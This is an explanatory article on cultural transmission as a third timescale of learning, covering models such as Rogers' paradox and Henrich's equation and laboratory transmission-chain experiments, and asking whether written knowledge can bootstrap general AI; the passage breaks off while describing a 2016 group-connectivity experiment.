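# Cultural transmission as a third timescale of learning, and whether written knowledge can produce general AI

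## Three timescales of human learning and the question they raise for AI

Cultural transmission is the passing of knowledge, skills or habits from one individual to another by any route other than genes, as when a child learns to knit from a grandparent or an engineer reads a manual. Biologists and psychologists often treat it as one of three processes that together produce an adult human's abilities. Genes change over many generations, and each person learns over a lifetime. Societies also keep and improve what their members have learned, so a newcomer can start from results that took other people centuries to reach.

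Cultural transmission matters to artificial intelligence because companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a large share of everything people have written. Writing is the most durable product of cultural transmission. Whether it is enough to start a general AI depends partly on what cultural transmission can do that genes and learning within a single lifetime cannot.

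### Genes, brains and shared knowledge

Genetic evolution changes how common each gene variant is in a population. Variants spread when their carriers leave more surviving offspring, and chance aside, this is the only feedback in the process. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares evolution to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a score for each attempt. In evolution, the score is the number of offspring. This process can produce detailed inherited behavior. Closely related species of deer mouse dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' type of burrow.

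Genetic evolution is slow even under strong selection. Until about 7,500 years ago, people stopped producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, soon after weaning. Once some populations kept dairy herds, variants that prolong lactase production spread among them. Geneticists estimate the advantage in one Scandinavian population at 9 to 19% per generation, which is very large for natural selection, yet the change still took thousands of years. When a person dies, relatives still carry copies of that person's genetic variants, but nothing the person learned was ever in the genome.

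Lifetime learning changes a brain, mostly by altering the strength of connections between nerve cells. Learners correct their mistakes by seeing the results, such as a burnt hand, a dropped catch or a listener's puzzled face. This learning takes anywhere from seconds to decades. The psychologist B. F. Skinner remarked that it is the only one of these processes a scientist can watch from moment to moment, in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* (2020). When learners die, whatever they did not pass on is lost.

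Cultural transmission changes a body of knowledge that no single person holds. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who helped found the modern study of cultural evolution, define culture as information that affects behaviour and that individuals acquire from others of their species through teaching, imitation and similar routes (quoted in full in *Trust and Cooperation*). People select among variants of this information when they decide whom to copy, favouring those who seem successful or prestigious and often whatever the majority does. They also change methods deliberately before passing them on, which has no counterpart in genetic inheritance.

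Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. Both kinds of change look faster over short intervals than over long ones. After controlling for this, artefacts and animals both changed by about 1% over a month. Over a year the typical figures were 2.2% for artefacts and 1.4% for animals, and over a thousand years 42% and 6%. Perreault attributes the faster change in artefacts to people altering things deliberately and to knowledge spreading between unrelated contemporaries, whereas genes pass only from one generation to the next. But the artefact figures measure changes in the size of objects, and a pot's wall can get thinner without anyone knowing more about pottery. Culture can also change very little over long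 periods, as when Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

Shared knowledge is not lost when one person who holds it dies, but it is lost if the last holder dies without teaching or recording it. Writing removes much of that risk, though it helps less with tacit knowledge, the skills people cannot fully put into words.

Many animals learn from one another, but cumulative culture seems to be rare. It is knowledge improved over generations until it exceeds what one person could invent alone, or in Boyd and Richerson's 1996 words, "behaviours that no individual could invent" (quoted in de Saint-Laurent, 2015, *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*). The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the mechanism a ratchet, in which the group keeps an improvement until somebody improves on it. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of worse versions first,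 according to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*.

The same article takes another example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by long leaching and toasting. Small residues of cyanide are too faint to taste but do serious harm over years, so an intelligent cook who tried skipping a step would notice nothing wrong. The full procedure survives because people copy it faithfully, sometimes against their own judgement. A society can therefore hold knowledge that none of its members could explain.

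### How much a genome can hold

The human genome seems too small to hold what adults know, which suggests that culture is more than a convenience. Each of the genome's roughly 3.1 billion positions (base pairs) has one of four letters, which is 2 bits of information. The genome can therefore hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes, and that has to cover the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. Other writers round differently. Zador gives a limit of about 1 gigabyte, and *AI Learning Efficiency*, an undated essay by a critic of the AI industry, gives about 700 megabytes. The essay compares its figure with the roughly 12 gigabytes of memory needed by a small language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

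Zador compares the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. A brain with 10<sup>11</sup> nerve cells and a thousand connections per cell has 10<sup>14</sup> connections. Specifying where one connection ends means picking one cell out of 10<sup>11</sup>, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits, so the whole list would need 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. That is roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, and since real nerve cells have more than a thousand connections, Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more. He calls it the "genomic bottleneck". The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 connections. The same method gives some 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes, so its genes can specify nearly every connection individually. Human genes can only supply rules for growing a brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*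 (2024) describes these rules as a compressed record of ancestral experience, which development unpacks into an initial wiring pattern and the mechanisms for learning the rest.

The argument is about wiring rather than knowledge. The genome's 775 megabytes could hold more than a thousand books of plain text, so its limited capacity does not by itself prove that no adult knowledge could be innate. But genes change much too slowly to have recorded tax law or the use of a telephone. *AI Learning Efficiency* points out that they also do not differ according to the language a person speaks. An infant adopted across the world grows up speaking the adoptive family's language, so tens of thousands of words, and everything people convey with them, have to come from outside.

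### Where the three-way division comes from

The idea that human behaviour develops on three timescales is older than the modern study of cultural evolution. In *Ape, Primitive Man, and Child* (1930), the Soviet psychologists Vygotsky and Luria distinguished evolutionary, historical and individual lines of development, and held that only all three together explain how a modern adult behaves. They rejected the then-popular theory that a child's development replays the history of the species. On their account, each line starts where the previous one leaves off and continues in a new direction. In the historical line, people's organs stay the same while their tools and symbols change. Half a century later, Skinner argued in *Selection by Consequences* (1981) that the same principle applies to species, individuals and cultures, with whatever had good consequences surviving.

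Boyd and Richerson modeled cultural transmission mathematically. Richerson, an ecologist, began in the early 1970s, when he had to teach a course on human ecology with a sociologist and could not find a good account of how cultural adaptations arise. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* recounts this from an interview with him, along with his chance discovery of the psychologist Donald Campbell, who had been trying to revive evolutionary thinking about society. In Boyd and Richerson's theory, genes and culture are two systems of inheritance that affect each other, and what people learn during their lives adds new variants to culture. The spread of lactase persistence is the standard example of genes and culture affecting each other.

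Tomasello's 1999 book *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* used this division to explain how human abilities arose in so little time. He argued that humans and apes diverged too recently for genes to have built each ability separately, so evolution must have supplied one main change, a capacity to share intentions, and culture did the rest. De Saint-Laurent objects that genetic evolution can speed up when a species alters its own environment, and that a small genetic difference can have large effects on the body and brain. These objections weaken the claim that there was only one change, but not the distinction between the three processes.

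In *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (2017), the linguist Simon Kirby describes individual learning, cultural transmission and biological evolution as forming a loop in the case of language. The way people learn shapes which languages survive being passed on, those languages affect which genes are useful, and the genes affect how people learn. Kirby also says language makes human inheritance open-ended because it can carry an unlimited range of messages.

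Some accounts of learning don't treat culture as a separate timescale. Zador describes two nested loops, with evolution outside and lifetime learning inside, and he includes learning by instruction in the inner one. Others separate slow childhood development from quickly learning particular facts. Whether culture is counted separately matters when the learner is a machine. In Zador's scheme, a neural network that starts from nothing has to redo the work of both evolution and learning, and he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for its training as "supervised learning". In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out that human cultural evolution produced the data on which the most capable models train. A language model therefore starts with the results of a great deal of searching that cultural evolution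 has already done.

### Pretraining as a kind of inheritance

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining. Engineers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Given a stretch of text, it produces a probability for every token that might come next. A program then computes a penalty, −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* was one half, the penalty is 1 bit; if it was one in a thousand, about 10 bits. The program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

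The model stores knowledge in its weights because that knowledge helps it predict text. Nobody teaches it grammar or geography directly, but a model that has learned French grammar has a lower prediction error on French text, and one that can add has a lower error on a page of worked sums. Guessing the next move well in the record of a chess game requires some knowledge of chess.

Pretraining resembles inheriting a culture, since the model acquires in months what many people found out over centuries and repeats almost none of their experiments. But children learn very differently. They get demonstrations as well as words, can ask what was meant, and try things out, whereas a model in pretraining only reads. They are also born with brains that genes have prepared. The model has an advantage over any person because engineers can copy its weights exactly, so what it has learned can outlast any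 particular machine, and a copy doesn't have to learn it again.

### Three meanings of "enough"

General AI has no agreed definition, but here it means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Some critics want more than performance. *AI Learning Efficiency* argues that a child hears at most about 105 million words by the age of four, a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model, and that a system which learns so inefficiently lacks an important part of intelligence. A definition by tasks ignores how much text the training used, but it still covers some learning, since picking up an unfamiliar job from a few examples is itself a cognitive task.

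People who say that written knowledge is, or is not, enough to bootstrap general AI can mean different things. The *imitation claim* is that learning to reproduce human text will by itself bring a system to human level. One argument for it is that predicting what a competent person writes next takes something like that person's competence, and it is hard to name a point below human ability where training a system to predict better would stop pushing it to improve. An argument against it is that text mostly records finished results and leaves out the trial and error behind them, as well as skills nobody managed to write down. Commercial chatbots are a poor test of the claim because companies follow pretraining with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning.

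The weaker *starting-point claim* is that text gives a system enough to begin with, and practice, experiment and feedback can then carry it further. The reasoning rests on a weakness of reinforcement learning that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe. The method strengthens successful actions, so it can learn nothing until a success occurs, and in a large world the wait for an accidental success may be hopeless. Suppose a problem takes twenty correct steps in a row, with a hundred options at each. Random guessing succeeds once in 10<sup>40</sup> attempts. A model that has read enough to choose correctly half the time succeeds about once in a million, which a computer can manage. On this view, text only has to make good attempts common enough for trial and error to learn from them, even if it doesn't contain the answer, so the claim can be true even if imitation alone always falls short.

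According to the *discovery claim*, existing text already contains what a system needs to find things that nobody yet knows, without new observations. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues doubt it. They think an algorithm trained on all human knowledge from before the double-slit experiment, the demonstration of wave behaviour that they credit with prompting quantum physics, could not have predicted the outcome. This is too strong as a general rule, because Louis de Broglie proposed that electrons behave as waves in 1924, three years before experiments showed it, by reasoning from published physics. But that physics included decades of puzzling measurements on light, and without them he would have had little reason to propose it. The discovery claim is much easier to defend in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory, than in chemistry or medicine.

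## Mathematical models of when knowledge accumulates

In the simplest mathematical model of social learning, a society with copiers does no better than one without them, even though copying spares individuals the effort of finding things out themselves. Since the 1980s, biologists and anthropologists have worked out which extra abilities make copying raise a population's average success, and which let knowledge grow past what one person could invent. Each model has precise assumptions about what its learners can do, so it is easy to see where a conclusion comes from and where it might fail for real people or machines.

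### Rogers' paradox

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) models a species whose environment has two possible states, each favouring a different behaviour. An animal's fitness (its expected number of surviving offspring) is *w* + *b* if it has the right behaviour and *w* − *b* if it has the wrong one. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability *u*, after which both states are equally likely.

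Some animals are individual learners, who examine the environment and always find the right behaviour. This reduces their fitness by *bc*, where *c* is between 0 and 1, leaving *w* + *b*(1 − *c*). The others are copiers, who adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. Copying reduces the benefit by only a fraction *s*. Let *q* be the share of copiers.

A copier's success depends on the age of its information. The animal it copies may itself have copied, and so on back to somebody who looked. The chance that this happened exactly *τ* generations ago is *q*<sup>*τ*−1</sup>(1 − *q*), and the chance of no disturbance since then is (1 − *u*)<sup>*τ*</sup>. After a disturbance the old behaviour is no better than a guess, which is worth *w* on average. Adding up all possible values of *τ* gives a copier's fitness:

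*w* + *b*(1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *u*) / [1 − *q*(1 − *u*)]

Rogers plotted the case *w* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0.9, *s* = 0 and *u* = 0.8. Individual learners then have a fitness of 1.1. A lone copier among them has 1.2, because its information is only one generation old, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers and their information gets older. If everyone copied, fitness would fall to 1. Copying stops spreading when 56% of the population does it. At that point everyone has a fitness of 1.1, the same as before copying appeared. Only 75% of the animals now behave correctly, down from 100%, but what the copiers save on learning makes up the difference.

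Biologists call this result Rogers' paradox because human culture plainly has helped people. Rogers took it as a reason to ask what real learners do that the animals in his model cannot. His copiers don't prefer successful individuals or useful behaviours, never improve what they copy, and copy regardless of how good the available information is.

The result also depends on a changing environment. If *u* is 0, the formula reduces to *w* + *b*(1 − *s*) for any number of copiers, provided somebody once worked out the right behavior. The same dependence applies to language models, which are pure copiers at the end of pretraining. Their knowledge of prices or software goes stale after the knowledge cutoff, the date after which no text went into their training data, while their knowledge of geometry does not.

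### Conditions under which copying helps

One way to resolve the paradox is to let the same animal do both kinds of learning. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, added learners who copy first and learn alone only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. In Rogers' example, the environment differs from the previous generation's in 40% of cases, since half of all disturbances leave it unchanged. If the whole population learns this way, 60% therefore copy the right behaviour and have a fitness of 2, while the other 40% notice the failure, learn alone and have a fitness of 1.1. If checking doesn't reduce fitness and never misleads, the average is 1.64, compared with 1.1 for a population without copying.

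Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda found that this strategy always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. Other strategies cannot displace it unless copying is very inaccurate or takes much more effort than learning alone, or the environment changes very fast. But learners must be able to tell whether a behaviour works. Faithful copying is safer when they cannot, as with slow harms such as the cyanide in bitter manioc.

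*Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) modelled learners at fixed locations who copied neighbours instead of random members of the population. In some conditions copying raised average fitness. In others it spread even though it pushed average fitness below that of individual learners, a worse outcome than any in Rogers' model.

These models show when copying pays, but they start with animals that can already copy. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, asked how natural selection could favour that ability in the first place. Suppose a skill adds *D* to fitness, and with probability *γ* the environment changes between generations and makes the old skill useless. An individual learner acquires the skill with probability *δ*, at a cost *C*<sub>I</sub>. A copier observes *n* random members of the previous generation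 and, if at least one has the skill, acquires it at a cost *C*<sub>S</sub>; otherwise it tries alone like everybody else. Having the ability to copy costs a fixed amount *K*, for instance in extra brain tissue. Copiers can then spread from small numbers if

[1 − (1 − *δ*)<sup>*n*</sup>] × (1 − *γ*) × [*D*(1 − *δ*) + *C*<sub>I</sub> − *C*<sub>S</sub>] > *K*

The expression 1 − (1 − *δ*)<sup>*n*</sup> is the chance that a copier surrounded by individual learners sees at least one person with the skill, and 1 − *γ* is the chance that the skill still works. The last bracket is the gain from copying instead of learning alone.

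With *D* = 1, *γ* = 0.1, *n* = 5 and equal costs for both ways of learning, the left side is about 0.52 for a skill that 30% of animals find unaided, so selection favours the ability to copy even if its cost is quite high. For a skill that 1% find, the left side is about 0.04. Copying would be most valuable for the hardest skills, but when copiers are rare there is almost nobody to copy those skills from. Once copiers are common, many animals have the skill, and the benefit of being able to copy easily exceeds the cost. Boyd and Richerson found the same barrier in a second model, in which a behaviour can improve gradually beyond what any individual could learn alone. They suggest that this is why traditions are widespread among animals but cumulative culture is rare.

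They also distinguish copying a method from being drawn to a place where one can discover it independently. If a few early humans discover how to strike useful flakes from rock, companions who spend time near the same rocks may discover it too. But each starts from scratch, so any improvement is lost when its inventor dies. In their account, knowledge accumulates only if learners can build on what others have already worked out.

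### How accurate copying has to be

Transmission fidelity is how accurately a learner reproduces what somebody showed or told them. In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) represented it by a number *p*, the probability of learning a skill in one attempt from someone who has it. In their model, people either have the skill or lack it, and nobody forgets it.

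If each pupil has one teacher and one attempt, and learns a skill with probability *p*, then a skill held by a share *x* of one generation reaches a share *px* of the next. A starting share *x*<sub>0</sub> becomes *x*<sub>0</sub>*p*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* generations. If *p* is 0.9, which is high by the standards of measured human transmission, the share after 20 generations is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, of its starting value. A single chain of 20 pupils, each taught by the one before, also has about a 12% chance of carrying the skill to the end.

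Three independent attempts change this a great deal. All three fail with probability 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or one in a thousand, so the chain survives 20 generations with probability 0.999<sup>20</sup>, about 0.98. If all three attempts are with the same teacher, however, the skill still dies out in the end, because a pupil whose teacher lacks it cannot learn it by trying harder. Half the holders are gone after about 700 generations. With *n* different teachers, picked at random from the previous generation, the share follows

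*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = 1 − (1 − *px*<sub>*t*</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>

and a pupil who meets one ignorant teacher can learn from another. With three teachers and *p* = 0.9, the share settles at about 99.9% and stays there. When a skill is rare, the right-hand side is close to *npx*<sub>*t*</sub>, so a new skill can establish itself if *pn* is greater than 1. Two teachers are enough if *p* exceeds 0.5, and with ten teachers a *p* of only 0.23 keeps a skill at 90%. In a small population bad luck can still eliminate a skill, though the expected wait grows very quickly with *p*.

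Other ways of maintaining a skill in the one-teacher case don't work well. To hold a skill at 90% with *p* = 0.9, about 47% of the people who fail to learn it from a teacher would have to discover it themselves, and a skill that easy to discover would hardly need cultural transmission. Alternatively, people with the skill would have to live, and so be available to teach, more than twice as long as everyone else.

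The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that the attempts are independent. Three teachers who learned from the same person and missed the same step are no better than one. Writing helps because any number of later readers can learn directly from a book, without the skill passing through twenty people first, though tacit knowledge still has to pass from person to person.

*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulates a group's whole stock of skills and tools. The group starts with two of ten possible basic items. At each step, one of four things happens: the group invents another basic item, combines two items it already has, modifies an item, or loses one. It tends to lose its less useful items sooner. Lewis and Laland tested many combinations of rates for these four events, running each combination ten times for 5,000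 steps.

Cumulative culture appeared only when losses made up at most 50% of all events, and it increased sharply when that share fell from 50% to 40%. The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of how rich and complex the culture became. The rate of combining explained 30%, the rate of modifying about 10%, and the rate of basic invention had no significant effect.

The threshold at one half follows from how the model is set up. Three of the four events add one item and the other removes one, so a group with loss rate *r* gains 1 − 2*r* items per step on average, which is negative when *r* is above 0.5. Lewis and Laland partly addressed this by running further simulations in which the rates varied independently, and loss still mattered most. In those runs, though, modification had more effect than combination, so the ranking of the creative processes is less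 secure. The simulation also has no learners. It uses loss to represent poor copying, based on a separate calculation that more accurate copying makes skills last longer. Lewis and Laland note that nobody had measured typical fidelity for different ways of learning or for different species.

### Henrich's equation and the size of a society

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) treated skill as a matter of degree, so copying could make a method worse or, with luck, better. He built the model to explain why the people of Tasmania lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia.

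Each of *N* learners has a skill level *z*. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person, and most fall short. Their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its peak lies a distance *α* below the level of the person they copied, so *α* measures how much skill a typical copy loses. Its width, *β*, measures how much copies differ from one another. The average result lies *βε* above the peak, where *ε* is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

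The rate of change follows in a few steps. Suppose the peak of the current generation's distribution is at *m*, so that average skill is *m* + *βε*. The highest of *N* draws from a Gumbel distribution also follows a Gumbel distribution, with the same width and a peak that is higher by *β* ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best person's expected skill is therefore *m* + *β* ln *N* + *βε*. The new generation's peak is *α* below that, and its average is *βε* above its own peak, which makes *m* + *β* ln *N* + 2*βε* − *α*. Subtracting the old average leaves

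Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

where Δ*z* is the change in average skill per generation. Copying losses pull skill down, and the chance of finding one exceptional person to copy pulls it up. Skill holds steady or grows if *N* is at least

*N*\* = e<sup>*α*/*β* − *ε*</sup>

A skill with *α*/*β* = 7 requires about 616 learners, one with *α*/*β* = 8 about 1,674, and one with *α*/*β* = 9 about 4,550. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the required population by e, about 2.72. Henrich estimated that a Tasmanian craft had 800 to 1,000 potential learners, which is enough for a skill at 7 but too few for one at 8. Isolation would therefore have let simple techniques keep improving while harder ones decayed.

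Exact copying produces no progress in this model, because Δ*z* is zero when *α* and *β* are both zero. Improvement requires both variation among imperfect copies, represented by *β*, and learners who pick out the best copy. Duplicating a language model's weights likewise neither improves nor degrades its skill. Training new models on the output of old ones is not exact copying, and it can reduce variety.

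In Henrich's model, letting people learn from their parents part of the time slows the change but leaves the threshold where it was. The long tail of the Gumbel distribution matters more, because it makes the best of a large group very good. With an ordinary bell curve, the best of *N* still improves as *N* grows, but more slowly, and if there were a ceiling on lucky copies, a larger population would eventually stop helping. With fixed *α* and *β*, a skill in a population below the threshold would decline forever. Henrich argues that people end up with simpler techniques, which are easier to copy, but the equation doesn't describe that change.

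The assumption that everybody recognises and can learn from the best person can be nearly met without any judgement, as Heyes (2020) describes in *Culture*. Young animals that fish for grubs with twigs may look at whoever has the most food, and then pick up a twig like the one they saw. The better method spreads because the food it yields attracts attention, even though no animal has compared the methods.

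### Rebuilding ideas instead of copying them

Every model so far treats a learner's version of an idea as a more or less accurate copy of the teacher's. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others who developed cultural attraction theory think this is usually wrong. People see a few actions or hear a few sentences, and combine them with what they already know to build their own version. It nearly always differs from the teacher's, but people with similar minds and surroundings tend to change an idea in similar directions. A form that these changes tend toward is called an attractor, and an idea can be stable across a society because everyone keeps rebuilding it near the same attractor.

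A simple formula shows how this differs from faithful copying. Let *z* be the teacher's version on some scale, *A* the attractor, and *k* the strength of the pull toward it, between 0 and 1. The pupil's version is

*z* + *k*(*A* − *z*) + error

where the error is random with a typical size of 1. If *k* is 0, the errors pile up, and after 100 generations the idea has typically wandered 10 units from where it began. If *k* is 0.3, its typical distance from *A* settles at about 1.4 and stays there indefinitely. Individual copying is equally noisy in both cases, so an observer who saw only that the tradition was stable would be wrong to infer that people copy accurately.

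This also changes how to read the one-teacher calculation, in which Enquist, Strimling and colleagues treat a skill that 47% of people would find unaided as a case where culture does little. An attraction theorist may consider such a case normal, since much of what persists in a culture is what people are already inclined to think or do. Attraction theorists often cite bloodletting, which appeared as a remedy in many unrelated societies.

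Attraction explains stability better than it explains accumulation. If *A* never moves, attraction pulls any improvement back toward what people find natural, and few people would find the long processing of manioc natural. The theory can allow for accumulation if knowledge moves the attractors. For example, a reader who knows how to cook will correct a recipe that calls for ten tablespoons of salt. Learners who understand why a method works can repair errors in what they were taught, and the more a society knows, the more errors its members can repair. Language models do something similar when they answer a question correctly despite mistakes in it.

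The two views may describe different parts of the same process. *Replication and emergence in cultural transmission* argues that traditions persist because learners accurately copy observable movements, even when they don't know what the movements are for. The rest of transmission can then be biased and change what is passed on, as attraction theorists hold.

### Accumulation without close imitation

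The philosopher Kim Sterelny accepts that each generation must reliably pass on what it knows, but denies that this usually takes close imitation. *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* (Sterelny, 2023) argues that much of what people learn is skill, and a skill is not a fixed procedure. Nobody can make a stone handaxe by repeating another person's movements, because every stone has a different shape and fractures differently. Tracking an animal or recognising a plant out of season has no characteristic movements to imitate. Experts therefore have to handle cases that no teacher showed them.

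Sterelny proposes instead that adults arrange an environment where learning is likely to succeed. Children get materials, company, advice and room to experiment in relative safety. Even separate names for two similar plants help, because they alert a child to look for a difference. With this support and practice, a novice can become as competent as the teacher without copying the teacher closely.

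He also thinks that models of step-by-step refinement miss much of how knowledge grows. Foragers may recognise hundreds or thousands of plant species. An observant person could learn to recognise any one of them alone, but not all of them in one lifetime, so the whole collection depends on culture. A large collection makes invention easier. People who know more plants are more likely to know a good source of glue, and once a community has cordage for snares, it can try nets, bags, bows and fitted clothes. This fits Lewis and Laland's simulations, in which combining and modifying existing items was important.

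Sterelny's disagreement with the fidelity models is narrow. In the calculation by Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, *p* is the chance that a pupil ends up with the skill, whether by imitation, explanation or years of practice. Sterelny disputes the inference from a high *p* to an inborn talent for precise imitation. His argument also counts against treating the record of a skill as equivalent to the skill. If expertise comes from combining instruction with practice on varied material, a learner who has only the instructions is missing part of what made transmission reliable.

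None of these models includes a further limit, the time that learning takes. Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021) note in *Beyond social learning* that apprentice adze-makers in one New Guinean village begin at 12 or 13 and may need ten years or more to reach the highest level. Among the Ache, hunter-gatherers of Paraguay, marksmanship peaks at about 40. The paper also argues that accumulation depends as much on people's willingness to give up old methods, and on how often they meet, as on accurate copying. In Henrich's equation skill can rise without limit, but a real craft can become so elaborate that an apprentice who has mastered it has little working life left to improve it. This limit is much weaker for machines, since pretraining on trillions of tokens covers more text than hundreds of people could read in their lives.

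## Laboratory experiments with chains and groups of learners

Mathematical models of cultural transmission must make assumptions about how accurately people copy and how well they choose whom to copy. Since the early 2000s, psychologists and anthropologists have tested these assumptions with small artificial societies in the laboratory, where a generation lasts minutes.

In a transmission chain, each participant does a task and leaves the result for the next. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett was using this method by 1932 to study how stories change in retelling. In a group design, several people work on the same problem at once and can see one another's attempts. Some experimenters replace group members one at a time to imitate births and deaths.

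Chains let researchers measure copying errors directly. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which each participant resized a picture of a stone handaxe to match the previous participant's version. People missed by up to about 3.4% each time. When other people modelled clay figurines by hand, the error was 8% for experts and 15% for novices. These errors go in no particular direction. If any error within 3.4% either way is equally likely, a typical chain will be about 20% off the original size after 100 copies.

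### Paper aeroplanes, towers and a wheel

Caldwell and Millen (2008) asked participants to fold a paper aeroplane that would fly as far as possible, or to build the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modelling clay. Newcomers replaced earlier members one after another. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, later participants generally did better in both tasks, even though a different person made each attempt and all had the same amount of time.

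Folding paper aeroplanes is an easy task for learners. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, point out that most people have folded one before, and that a newcomer can copy a plane by following its creases. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, repeated the task with 543 students. In chains where each person saw one predecessor's plane, planes in the eighth generation flew 1.21 metres farther than those in the first, but people who folded eight planes on their own improved by 1.38 metres.

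Four- to six-year-olds can build a tripod-shaped tower after seeing one, but they don't come up with it alone. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* reports that chains of children didn't produce it either, although the researchers had expected them to get there by pooling their ideas.

Adults can improve a design without knowing why it works. In 2019 a team led by the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex gave 140 students in Lille a wheel that rolled down a sloping one-metre track. Each of its four spokes carried a weight that the students could slide in or out. Weights close to the axle make the wheel accelerate faster, and an off-centre arrangement can give it a better start. The students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds.

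In 14 of the chains, which passed on nothing else, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum possible speed was about 154, so these chains achieved over 70% of the possible improvement. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would reach the bottom first. They scored 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

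Students in the other 14 chains could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Of 56 inherited theories, only six mentioned both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

The psychologist Olivier Morin, who was not on Derex's team, objected in the Scientific American article *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding is still understanding. Students mostly avoided arrangements that slowed the wheel in both ways, so they were not tinkering blindly. The experiment also did not test solo learners, and one person with 25 attempts might have done as well as a chain of five.

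### Group size and separation

Henrich's equation predicts that a skill needs a minimum number of learners to survive. Derex and three colleagues tested the effect of group size in 2013 with a computer game, described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. They put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After a short instruction video, each student drew either an arrowhead or a more complex fishing net in each of 15 rounds, and the game scored the drawing by how much food it would catch. After every round, players saw their teammates' designs and scores. Most players' first tools were worse than those in the video. By the end, players in groups of 8 and 16 had matched or beaten the video's examples, with little difference between the two sizes.

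Larger groups were also likelier to have somebody still drawing the net in the last round. Derex later estimated that a player alone would have an 80% chance of settling for the arrowhead. If players in a group of *n* decide independently, the chance that at least one keeps the net is 1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>, which comes close to what happened:

| Group size | Groups | Groups still drawing the net | Prediction, 1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup> |
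|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 7 (47%) | 36% |
| 4 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 59% |
| 8 | 12 | 10 (83%) | 83% |
| 16 | 12 | 11 (92%) | 97% |

So the complex design survived in large groups mainly because they contained more people who might keep it. In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse, because their members were less able to make the net than the results of small groups would imply. Derex and his co-authors answered in *Derex et al. reply* (2014) that the share of individuals who kept the net rose with group size, though not significantly (*P* = 0.11). The data cannot settle the disagreement. If the estimate is based on the pairs alone, each player has a 27% chance of keeping the net instead of 20%, and the larger groups fall short of the prediction by only one or two groups at each size. Neither side disputes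 that more of the large groups kept the net.

Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, also found an advantage for larger groups, with 80 participants solving jigsaw puzzles. Fay and colleagues found no such advantage. Over eight generations in their chains, flights got 0.22 metres longer when people saw two predecessors' planes instead of one, and 0.23 metres shorter when they saw four. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The most likely reason is that participants had to look at every plane, good or bad, whereas players in the 2013 game could concentrate on the best design. Judges who compared photographs of the planes found that participants copied less accurately when they saw more of them. Henrich's equation assumes that learners can find and copy the best person, and a larger group may not help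 when they can't.

A larger group can also make less progress if everyone copies the same success. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had 144 students combine ingredients, three at a time, into a remedy for a virtual virus. The six starting ingredients allow 56 combinations, two of which unlock a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Better combinations with A1 lead to A2 and then A3, and the B line works the same way. The next advance requires both A3 and B3.

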